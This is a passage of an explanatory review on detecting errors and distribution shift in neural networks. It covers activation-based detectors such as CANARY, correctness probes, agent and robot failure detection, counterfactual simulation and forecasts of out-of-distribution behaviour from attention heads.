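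After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the scores rose to 0.937 and 0.911. But this mistake cannot explain most of the results on standard benchmarks. A check for it flagged only one of 24 common pairs of familiar and OOD datasets, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, probably just because those two are hard to separate.

Ordinary detectors also still performed worse than an oracle after the correction. In 19 clean settings, the oracle, a linear classifier with access to OOD examples, separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The activations contained most of the information needed to separate the two, but these detectors had no way to identify which part of it was relevant.

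This supports Li and colleagues' second point more than their first. It also suggests a practical reply for people who build detectors, which is that a detector can be useful without recognizing every unfamiliar input. It can improve on confidence by catching some errors that confidence misses, as long as it doesn't miss too many that confidence catches.

### When a second signal helps

Kalita and Singh tested whether a signal that does not use hidden activations could detect wrong answers. They made six small changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or added noise, and measured how much the network's answers changed. On clean images, this measure was worse than the network's confidence at detecting errors. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

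They trace the result to the margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits. A change to the image can alter the answer only if

margin ≤ √2 × (distance that the logits move)

The toy classifier's logits for the cat photograph are 4, 1 and 0, so the margin is 3. The logits must move by at least 3/√2, or about 2.1, to change the answer. An image with a large margin will therefore usually keep its label, and the margin is already available from the original output. Among clean images with similar margins, how far the logits moved was almost useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.515.

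The extra signal was more useful when confidence was misleading. Changes in the network's answers separated adversarial examples from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. They also helped with noisy images, but that gain did not extend to kinds of shift that were missing from the data used to fit the combination.

### Looking for what confidence leaves out

Shin and Kim designed a detector, CANARY, to find the part of a network's internal activity that its confidence doesn't reflect. Confidence is a single number, while the penultimate layer of ViT-B/16 has 768 neurons. A small change in the activations along one particular direction can affect confidence, but small changes in the other 767 directions leave it almost the same. Most of those 767 directions may have nothing to do with errors.

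CANARY works in four steps:

1. Take the penultimate activations of the training images that the network classified correctly, and use principal component analysis to find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Remove these from each activation vector. The remainder is called the residual.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that class.
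3. Convert this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images. A low percentile means unusually far away or unusually unconfident.
4. Combine the two percentiles:

score = w × log(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) × log(residual percentile)

A low score marks an answer as likely to be wrong. The weight on confidence, w, was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the main networks, so the score still depends mostly on confidence.

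Suppose w is 0.9 and an image is at the 40th percentile for confidence. If its residual is at the 50th percentile, the score is −0.89. If its residual is at the 2nd percentile, the score is −1.22, about the same as for an image with a residual at the 50th percentile and confidence at the 28th. An unusual residual therefore makes the detector more likely to flag the image, but doesn't override confidence.

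The first step removes the directions that vary most because these mainly separate the classes, and the network already uses that information to compute confidence. Shin and Kim found evidence of this overlap when they compared an image's residual with those of its predicted class instead of those of all training images. This raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 5.6 percentage points when they used residuals alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they added confidence. They kept the comparison by class because it still helped on natural shifts such as ImageNet-A.

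### How much CANARY adds

CANARY raised the average AUROC for detecting errors across the 77 shifted test sets from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16, from 0.8531 to 0.8576 for ConvNeXt-B and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4. The gains were larger on natural shifts than on corrupted images. CANARY adds about 50 microseconds of computation per image on a consumer graphics card.

Shin and Kim emphasize CANARY's reliability. Across five networks and 77 test sets each, CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 cases on a version of AURC that subtracts the lowest value possible for the network's accuracy. On AUROC, it did so in 379 cases, and its largest loss was 0.0002. But 375 of the 385 cases use corrupted copies of the same ImageNet photographs, so they are far from independent tests. The combined score also gives confidence a high weight, which limits how much worse than confidence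 it can perform.

CANARY's gains were largest for networks whose confidence was worst at detecting errors on ordinary validation images, which a user could check in advance. For two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same design and pretraining but different fine-tuning, CANARY raised the AUROC by 0.0042 for the version with less reliable confidence and by 0.0008 for the other. Two versions of one network are limited evidence, but the same trend appeared across nine ImageNet networks.

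CANARY's settings come entirely from familiar data, whereas NAC's published settings relied on examples of OOD images. CANARY's small gains are therefore a more credible guide to what a user could expect. On CIFAR-100, however, fDBD, another activation-based detector, had a higher average AUROC than CANARY on both networks tested. fDBD did much worse than confidence on some ImageNet tests, so its advantage depends on the network.

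Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a confident error if the image's activations are typical of the wrong class. The dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment could cause this problem. If an image of a dog produces activations typical of a cat, its residual will be typical too, and the network may be as confident as it is about a real cat. Shin and Kim suggest adding information from outside the penultimate layer, such as features of the original image.

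## Training detectors to predict errors from activations

CANARY, Shin and Kim's detector, compares an image's activations only with those of images the network classified correctly. A supervised detector also learns from the network's mistakes. Researchers run the network on labeled inputs, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict from the activations which answers are wrong.

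Labelled errors can help the classifier find the few neurons that predict errors, which a detector fitted only to normal data can't do. But the classifier may learn a pattern that is associated with errors only in its training data.

### How a correctness probe works

A correctness probe is a probe trained on these right-or-wrong labels. It is usually a logistic regression:

p(answer is right) = sigmoid(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

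The h's are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a layer has activations of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 2, and b is 0.3. The sum is 0.3, so the probability is 0.57. If the third activation is 1 instead of 0, the sum rises to 2.3 and the probability to 0.91.

The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an input's activations lie along it. Most methods in this section either do this or use a whole layer in some other way, so they don't identify a single neuron that signals failure.

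*H-Neurons* (2025) is an exception. It trains classifiers with most of their weights pushed to zero, leaving a small set of neurons that predict when a language model will hallucinate, or make something up. Trained on general-knowledge questions, the classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons detect hallucinations but found that they aren't special, because they come from groups of neurons that rise and fall together. If ten neurons carry the same signal, a method that favours zero weights will keep one or two of them more or less arbitrarily. No neuron was selected on all three of the question sets tested.

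### Whether probes transfer to other tasks

The hard test for any probe is to apply it, without retraining, to a kind of data it was not trained on. Probes for language models have often failed this test. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a popular truthfulness benchmark, and tested it on eight other datasets, where its accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance.

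Above-chance accuracy on a new dataset is weak evidence that a probe has found a general signal of truthfulness. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), probes trained on one of ten datasets often did better than chance on the others, but a simple score computed from the logits achieved most of the same performance. After the score's performance was subtracted from the probes', most pairs of datasets showed little or no transfer.

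*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks have quite different weights, which probably explains why they transfer poorly between tasks. Combining several probes did not fix the problem. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained only on simple true and false statements also worked on logical variations of them and on short question answering. This happened only in the more capable models tested, so some of the earlier failures may reflect weak models. The paper calls its evidence preliminary and did not test long answers.

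### Problem difficulty as a shortcut

A probe can also predict an error before the model makes it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations at the last token of a programming problem, before the model had written any code. The probe predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Since there was no code yet, the probe must have used information about the problem, most likely how hard it would be for the model, rather than detecting a bug.

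Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured how much of a probe's performance comes from this. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model for programming, write up to ten programs for each problem. A probe on its activations at the end of each program had an AUROC of 0.895 over all the programs. When they compared only right and wrong programs for the same problem, the AUROC fell to 0.620. A probe given only the problem scored 0.891 overall, so including the finished program added just 0.004.

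*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly found that activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty when comparing answers to different questions. The activations still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

Knowing which problems are hard helps a user decide which answers to check, but it doesn't help them choose the best of ten programs for one problem. A probe that learned to recognize hard problems of one kind also may not recognize hard problems of another.

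### What simple baselines achieve

Length can also be a shortcut. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The agents served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Many failures were silent, meaning that the agent stopped early with a polite message and no error. The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now fairly old model, which completed only 64 of 660 tasks.

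The main detector records the average and spread of each activation over successful runs and doesn't learn from labelled failures. It measures how far each step of a new run lies from that average and scores the run by its most unusual step. The table compares its AUROC for detecting failed runs with those of three alternatives. One of these, the text distance, converts what the agent wrote into a vector and measures how far that vector is from those of successful runs.

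| Signal | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Text distance | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Counting the steps in a run provides a good part of the activations' ability to predict failure and takes almost no computation. When the researchers removed the part of the activation score that length could explain, its AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. The activations therefore contain some extra information, but reporting only the higher figure would overstate their usefulness. Length is also an unreliable signal, since failed airline runs were longer than successful ones and failed shop runs were slightly shorter.

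The ranking also depends on the task and the model. On arithmetic problems, the same model's activation distance scored 0.65, while transcript length scored 0.76. With a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, activation distance scored 0.73 and transcript length scored 0.58.

Training on labelled failures didn't help much here. On a smaller set of 165 runs, a supervised probe scored 0.793, while the distance, which needs no labels, scored 0.842. Naagarajan and Streif attribute this to having only 21 successful runs, too few to fit a probe with 4,096 weights. However, the distance's score was inflated because it compared successful runs with an average that included them. When each successful run was compared with an average that excluded it, the distance scored 0.781, about the same as the probe.

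Naagarajan and Streif also looked for a single sparse autoencoder feature that could predict errors. The best one scored 0.63 on the customer-service runs, compared with 0.80 for the distance over all activations.

A detector with a decent AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail. With its threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, the researchers' combined detector would catch about 32 of the failures and raise 95 false alarms, so about a quarter of its warnings would be right. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs failed, about 6% of its warnings would be right.

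The same problem affects attempts to find the step where a run went wrong. On three sets of failed runs, always choosing the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these runs the agent had given up, and the labels mark the point where it did.

### Treating the layers as a signal

Shortcuts in image classifiers are less obvious, and a detector can use several layers at once. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) proposes that errors disturb how activations change from layer to layer, and that this disturbance is no longer visible in the output. The method uses tools from signal processing, which engineers use to analyze sound and vibration.

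The classifier is a ResNet-50 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its weights stay fixed. The detector works in three steps:

1. Take the activations at five points in the network. At each point, unroll every channel's map into a line of numbers, as if it were a recording.
2. Summarize these lines with 112 numbers. Of these, 64 come from a short-time Fourier transform, which measures how strong each frequency is in short stretches of the signal. Another 32 come from wavelets, which measure variation at several scales, and 16 come from simple statistics such as the mean and variance.
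3. Feed the five summaries in order to a small recurrent network, which outputs the probability that the classifier is wrong.

Training starts with ordinary errors, then adds rotated, shifted and noisy images, and finally adversarial ones. But the main test uses only ordinary CIFAR-10 errors, so it doesn't show how the detector handles a distribution shift it wasn't trained on.

The detector's AUROC averaged 0.790 over three training runs, but the runs varied widely. They scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, with a standard deviation of 0.253, and the second did no better than chance. Softmax confidence scored 0.505. The other six baselines were the energy score (0.529), temperature scaling (0.519), MC dropout (0.511), an ensemble of three networks (0.502), the Mahalanobis distance (0.327) and ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input (0.557). With a smaller network, ResNet-18,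 the detector scored 0.519.

The baselines are a bigger concern. Softmax confidence normally detects errors on CIFAR-10 well, as it did in Gogulapati's experiment. A score of 0.505 means that the ResNet-50 was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, which would be very strange for a network with 94% accuracy. Something unusual about the classifier or the test probably explains the score, and until the cause is known, the gap between the detector and softmax confidence means little. The first training stage also used examples from the CIFAR-10 validation set, which supplied the test errors, so any overlap between the training and test examples would raise the detector's score.

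There is little direct evidence for the theory behind the method. Arunan J measured "spectral drift", the difference between the frequencies in one layer and the next. It averaged 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, with a spread of about 1 within each group. If both groups were normally distributed, drift alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54. In one run without the Fourier features, on which the drift measure depends, the detector's score was 0.958, up from 0.909 with them. That run may have differed in other ways, such as how long it trained, but it doesn't support the idea that frequency is what matters.

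### Warning signs in a robot controller

A robot's errors unfold over time, so a detector might warn of a failure before it happens. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for such warnings in OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They tested it on five simulated tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

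The researchers changed only the model's input image, covering part of it with a black rectangle. This cut successful attempts from 57 in 100 to 17 in 100. At every step they recorded a vector of activations from inside one of the model's blocks, and they labelled steps shortly before a failure as warning steps. A failure could be picking up the wrong object, dropping an object or making no progress. If the logger found none of these, it recorded the failure at the moment time ran out.

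They compared three scores:

- A logistic regression, trained on the activations to separate warning steps from other steps.
- A mean-difference score, which measures how far the activations lie along the line from the average of successful attempts to the average of failed ones.
- Action disagreement, which ignores the activations. It slightly shifts the image several times and measures how much the robot's chosen movements vary.

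On failed attempts with the black rectangle, the logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.972 at block 16. The mean-difference score had 0.654, and action disagreement had 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

The researchers then tested both activation scores on a new shift without retraining, using attempts in which the camera image was moved sideways or up and down ("camera jitter"). The logistic regression fell to 0.689, while the mean-difference score barely changed, at 0.635. The logistic regression lost nearly all of its lead, so much of what it had learned was probably specific to the first set of attempts. The researchers also tried changing the colours, but this caused no failures to detect.

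Even the 0.972 is less impressive than it looks, because the probe was tested on near-repeats of its training attempts, with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The labels may also offer a shortcut. When a failure is dated to the moment time runs out, the warning steps are always the last ones, so a probe could find them just by tracking how long the robot had been working. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their probe might be detecting progress through the task or general image quality.

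They also caution that the result doesn't show that activations contain information missing from the camera image. A small network trained directly on the pixels might do just as well, but they didn't test one. The probe's frequent warnings would also make it unpleasant to use. With the threshold set so that 5% of steps on clean images exceeded it, the probe started an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt on those images.

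An earlier system, *SAFE* (2025), uses a stricter test. It trains a failure detector on successful and failed attempts at several tasks, then applies the detector to unseen tasks. It reports that the detector generalizes, which suggests that some failure signals in robot models aren't tied to one task.

### Comparing the probe's answer with the model's

A probe can predict the answer itself instead of whether the model is right or wrong. If the probe and the model disagree, the model may have failed to use information it had. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested this on an artificial task in *Legible Failures*. Each prompt assigns a different duty to each of eight people or things, adds 64 random tokens, and then asks for the duty of one of the eight.

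One study trained a probe to predict the correct duty from a model's activations. When the models answered wrongly, the probe predicted the correct duty about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight duties at random. The study then scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative if the probe disagreed with the model. For example, if the probe is 80% confident, an answer scores 0.8 when the probe agrees with it and −0.8 when the probe disagrees.

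Across 16 models, this score's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence without the sign gave no measurable gain, so the improvement came from the disagreement. The researchers then froze the probes and tested six models with new words, new distracting text, or a different amount of distraction. In these tests, the score's AUROC was on average 0.100 higher than that of the model's confidence.

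However, the entropy of the model's answer, which needs no probe, scored only 0.025 lower than the probe on the original task (95% interval for the difference: −0.025 to 0.078). The probe also needs a list of possible answers in advance. The original task has a short list, but such a probe would be hard to build for a model that writes essays.

### Locating a task variable by swapping activations

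The robot probe seems to have relied partly on patterns that stopped working after the shift. To avoid this, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) suggests using only the activations that the model uses to solve the task. If the model gets familiar questions right by computing certain intermediate results, it will probably get a new question wrong if that question disrupts those results.

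One of their tasks asks questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $12? Item: $8." Earlier research had worked out how a language model solves it. The model makes two checks, and the answer is "yes" only if both are true:

- Is the price above the lower limit?
- Is the price below the upper limit?

Each check is a variable with two possible values. To use a variable, the researchers first have to find where the model stores it, which they do by copying activations from one question to another. Take two questions that the model answers correctly:

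- Base: an item at $8, with limits of $5 and $12. Both checks are true, so the answer is "yes".
- Source: an item at $7, with limits of $10 and $15. The lower check is false, so the answer is "no".

The next step is to run the base question but replace the part of its activations thought to store the lower check with the same part from the source. If that part does store the lower check, the model should behave as if $8 were below the lower limit and answer "no". Flipping one answer to "no" isn't enough evidence, because damaging the activations might do that too. The swap also has to turn "no" into "yes" when it supplies a true value that the base question lacked, and leave the answer unchanged when both questions have the same value.

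The variable may be spread over many neurons, so the method, called distributed alignment search, looks for directions in activation space. For a single direction q of length 1, the swap is:

new activations = base + (q·source − q·base) × q

Here q·source is the source's position along the direction q. Suppose the base activations are (3, 1), the source activations are (1, 5) and q is (0.6, 0.8). The base's position along q is 2.6 and the source's is 4.6. The swap adds the difference, 2, times q to the base, which gives (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6). This vector has the source's position along q and is otherwise the same as the base.

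To find the right directions, the search runs many swaps, compares the model's answers with those the two-check account predicts, and adjusts the directions to reduce the difference. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of correctly answered questions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their main model, they found the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-dollar part of the item's price.

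### Counterfactual simulation

Once they have located a variable, the researchers can test whether the model computes it properly on an unfamiliar question. Suppose a question uses a lira sign instead of a dollar sign, and the model answers "yes". If it followed its usual method, both checks came out true. Counterfactual simulation tests this in three steps:

1. Copy the lower check from the lira question into several familiar questions that the model is known to answer correctly.
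2. Work out what each answer should become if the copied value is "true". For a familiar question whose price is too low but not too high, it should change from "no" to "yes".
3. Calculate the share of familiar questions whose answers come out as predicted.

If the copied value works in nine out of ten cases, the lira question's score is 0.9. If the lira sign has disrupted the check, the copied value might work in only four, for a score of 0.4. The researchers test the upper check in the same way.

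Unlike a correctness probe, the method needs no examples of wrong answers. It can also use the probability of the predicted answer instead of a simple match. But a high score shows only that the model computed a clear value that controls its answer. If the model misread 70 lira as 7 and then made the check clearly, the wrong value would work just as well in the familiar questions, so the score would still be high.

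### Value probing

Each of those swaps requires running the model again. Value probing avoids this by training a small classifier, on questions the model answered correctly, to predict the variable's value from the located directions. For a new question, the score is the probability of the more likely value. If the classifier gives the lower check a 98% chance of being true, the model has probably computed it properly. If it gives 55%, the activations lie between the two values and the answer is suspect.

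Unlike a correctness probe, value probing uses no wrong answers in training. Huang and colleagues hoped that the score would also be low when activations fell outside the usual range. But when a variable has only two values, a linear classifier can give extreme activations a very high score, much as scaled-up images can receive very high softmax confidence.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks:

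- Prices, as described above.
- Names. In a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were working at the shop. Tom decided to give a book to", the model has to supply the name that occurs only once. Researchers call this indirect object identification.
- Cities, where the model names the country that a city is in.
- Multiple choice, using MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.
- Harry Potter. The model has instructions to pretend that it doesn't know the books, and it fails if it says which one a passage comes from.

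Each task had two shifts that changed the wording or format but not the method needed to solve it. The shifts were chosen because they lowered the model's accuracy, and testing used equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts. Its average AUROC was 13.84% above earlier baselines. Its AUROC was 0.856 on the lira questions and 0.997 on name questions that used Chinese names instead of American ones.

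The table gives the AUROCs of the other methods. For "Confidence", it shows the best of four versions, which favors this method because a user wouldn't know in advance which version to choose. The last two columns use the located variables.

| Task and shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe on last token | Probe on task variables | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 |
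| Prices: typing errors | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.870 |
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 |
| Names: rephrased | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.665 | 0.805 |
| Cities: other language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 |
| Cities: misleading examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 |
| Multiple choice: new option labels | 65% → 60% | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.777 |
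| Multiple choice: distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 |

An ordinary probe failed badly when the names task was rephrased as a short story that asks which of the two characters probably receives the object. The probe, which reads the last token of the prompt, had an AUROC of 0.822 on the original wording but only 0.444 on the new wording, so it tended to rate wrong answers above right ones there. No one could have predicted this failure from the original score alone.

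The two probe columns use the same method but take activations from different places. In the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, the task variable is at the last token, so the two columns are nearly identical. On the first six shifts, the average AUROC is 0.70 for the last token and 0.81 for the task variables. This is the clearest evidence that the model's own variables make better predictors. On the rephrased names, however, a probe on background activity outside those variables scored 0.749, while the probe on the variable itself scored 0.665.

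Value probing did well on prices and the rephrased names but poorly on cities. Counterfactual simulation's score also depended on how the researchers measured the model's response. On the lira questions, it scored 0.856 when they extracted the final "yes" or "no", which requires knowing what form the answer will take, and 0.624 when they used the probabilities of the first tokens.

### Where confidence held up

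Confidence was still highly competitive when the model had to give a short answer in a fixed form. It scored 0.810 on familiar multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.785 for counterfactual simulation, and 0.931 on the longer Harry Potter passages. It did worst on prices, where the model often reasons for several sentences before answering, which spreads the answer's probability over many possible wordings.

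In the cities task, confidence gradually became a worse predictor of errors. Huang and colleagues showed the model two cities from the same country, each labelled with that country, then asked for the country of a third city from somewhere else. With two examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, the best confidence measure scored 0.933 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.932. With two from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. So confidence worked until the examples began to mislead the model badly, and only then was counterfactual simulation worth the extra effort.

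### The cost of needing a known mechanism

Counterfactual simulation takes a lot of compute because each new question needs several more passes through the model. Huang and colleagues left out a 70-billion-parameter model for this reason. A much bigger limitation is that someone must first know how the model solves the task. The researchers took their accounts of the five tasks from earlier research, but no such account exists for most of what people ask language models to do, such as summarizing a contract.

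They reply that partial knowledge can be enough. For multiple choice, they used only the fact that the model stores the position of the option it has chosen, without knowing how it works out answers in law or algebra. This gave an AUROC of 0.810 when they added a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A", compared with 0.770 for confidence. Knowing about positions probably helps here because this shift interferes with choosing between options. It might not help much if the questions were instead about an unfamiliar subject.

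They also suggest that automated tools could propose the mechanisms. The search assumes that the variable lies along straight directions in activation space, which isn't always true.

### A later test on computer code

Campos and colleagues adapted both methods to a task in which a language model writes a program, then gives a one-word verdict on whether the program is correct. The detector predicts whether that verdict is right. The mechanism has a single variable, which is either "yes" or "no". The researchers located this variable by swapping activations between programs on which the model's verdict was right.

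Detectors were trained on programs in one language and tested on another, using Python, C++ and Java. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the average AUROC of an ordinary correctness probe fell from 0.761 to 0.668 when the language changed. The AUROC of value probing fell only from 0.758 to 0.728, while that of confidence stayed at about 0.64. Six randomly chosen directions did much worse than the six found by the search, so value probing's gain didn't come just from using fewer numbers.

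With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, neither method was significantly better than the alternatives. In some of its layers, the swaps gave the predicted verdict more than 90% of the time, but value probing on those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58. Huang and colleagues had generally found that better swaps went with better predictions, except when the swaps were already almost perfect. A variable can control the model's verdict without showing whether the verdict is right, since a model can give an equally definite verdict on a bad program and a good one.

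Detectors transferred less well to a new kind of problem than to a new language. Campos and colleagues trained detectors for Qwen3-Coder-30B on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. Every detector scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Confidence scored 0.55, barely better than guessing.

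## Predicting a model's behaviour before it meets shifted data

Correctness probes and value probing evaluate one answer at a time, after the unfamiliar input has arrived. A developer choosing between two trained models needs to know beforehand which will perform better on data that is new to both. Accuracy on familiar data is often not enough to tell, because two models can match on it and differ widely on other data.

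In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created an extreme case of this problem. They trained 270 small models that all did almost perfectly on familiar data, then tried to use each model's internal activity on that data to predict how it would treat a new kind of input. (This is a different group from Li, Lu and colleagues, who criticized OOD detectors.)

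### Two rules that fit the same training data

Each model reads a string of brackets and answers "true" or "false". Two rules fit the training data:

- Equal count: the answer is "true" if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: the answer is "true" if, in addition, every closing bracket closes an earlier opening one.

Half of the training strings, such as `(()())`, satisfy both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule, and half, such as `(()((`, satisfy neither. The OOD strings satisfy only the equal-count rule. For example, `))((()` has three brackets of each kind but starts with two unmatched closing brackets. A model that counts outputs "true" for these strings, while a model that checks nesting outputs "false". Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy by the nesting rule, so 0% means pure counting and 100% means pure nesting.

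The researchers trained transformers with one, two or three layers, and varied the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay. They trained 15 models for each combination, with different starting weights and orders of training examples. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the OOD strings, 66 models scored 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. In the most extreme case, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data changed OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

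Eighteen of the one-layer models followed neither rule on the OOD strings. They answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. This shortcut gets half of the "false" training strings wrong, so the models can't have been using it on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect it is left over from early in training and the models learned to override it only on familiar strings. The shortcut appeared only in models trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network no longer needs. Many other one-layer models seemed to pass through the same stage during training.

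### Attention patterns that track nesting

An attention head gives each position in the text a set of weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information that position takes from itself and each earlier position. These weights are internal activity, but not neuron activations. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer.

To see what they looked for, count the opening brackets minus the closing ones at each point in `))((()`:

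| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( | ) |
| Running total | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A negative total breaks the nesting rule, so positions 1 to 3 are violations. A head tracks nesting if a single threshold separates its weights on violations from its weights on other positions. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

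Most of these heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the running total is negative at the end of the string, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions. The total here ends at 0, so a violation-detecting head would give more weight to positions 1 to 3, and a sign-matching head to positions 4 to 6. Sign-matching heads were much more common.

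The forecast is that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings will follow the nesting rule on new ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule, defined as OOD accuracy above 50%. But only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. Earlier work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with nearly uniform attention, so the other 32% may have had no distinctive head to find.

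The researchers also compared the forecast with two alternatives. One was a classifier trained on five general statistics of the attention weights unrelated to nesting, such as the largest weight. The other used only the model's depth, width and weight decay. The table gives each method's AUROC for identifying the models that followed the nesting rule.

| Basis for the forecast | New models, familiar settings | New models, new settings |
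|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who has already tested models trained with the same settings can therefore make the best forecast without looking inside the new one. Internal activity becomes useful when the settings are new. The general statistics did about as well as the hierarchical heads, so the forecast doesn't depend on understanding what the heads do. One advantage of the heads is that a person could propose the rule without learning it from tested models.

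### A second test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 larger models, each with about 19 million parameters, trained to turn statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb is also the main clause's auxiliary, so a model can get the question right by moving either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary to the front.

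Moving the main auxiliary turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences but split into two groups on sentences like this.

This time the researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had one. The head's presence predicted that a model would follow the main-auxiliary rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. These figures imply that about two thirds of all the models followed the rule, so a model with the head was only somewhat more likely than average to follow it. About 40% of the 20 models without the head also followed it.

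The AUROC was 0.76, lower than in the bracket task with familiar settings. But these models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their settings could not have predicted anything.

### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

The forecast may work because the heads carry out the rule. Li and colleagues tested this in the bracket models by making every head attend equally to all the positions available to it. This removes any pattern in the attention but leaves the rest of the model intact.

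Models with violation-detecting heads then did worse on the OOD strings, as expected if those heads help to check nesting, while models with sign-matching heads did better. Both types of head were associated with the nesting rule, but the sign-matching heads apparently counteracted it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, had weaker effects in the same directions.

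This result holds when heads are classified by their behaviour on OOD strings. The forecast instead uses heads classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, and ablating those tended to lower OOD accuracy whichever type they were. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on OOD strings. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can be associated with a rule and still suppress it, but it is weaker evidence that the heads used for the forecast do so.

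In the question models, ablating the heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads predicted the rule but did not measurably help or hinder it. Li and colleagues describe the suppression in the bracket task as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers even though the hair itself doesn't affect pain. Sign-matching heads might likewise be a side effect of learning about nesting. These heads were more common in models trained with weight decay, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-bracket shortcut.

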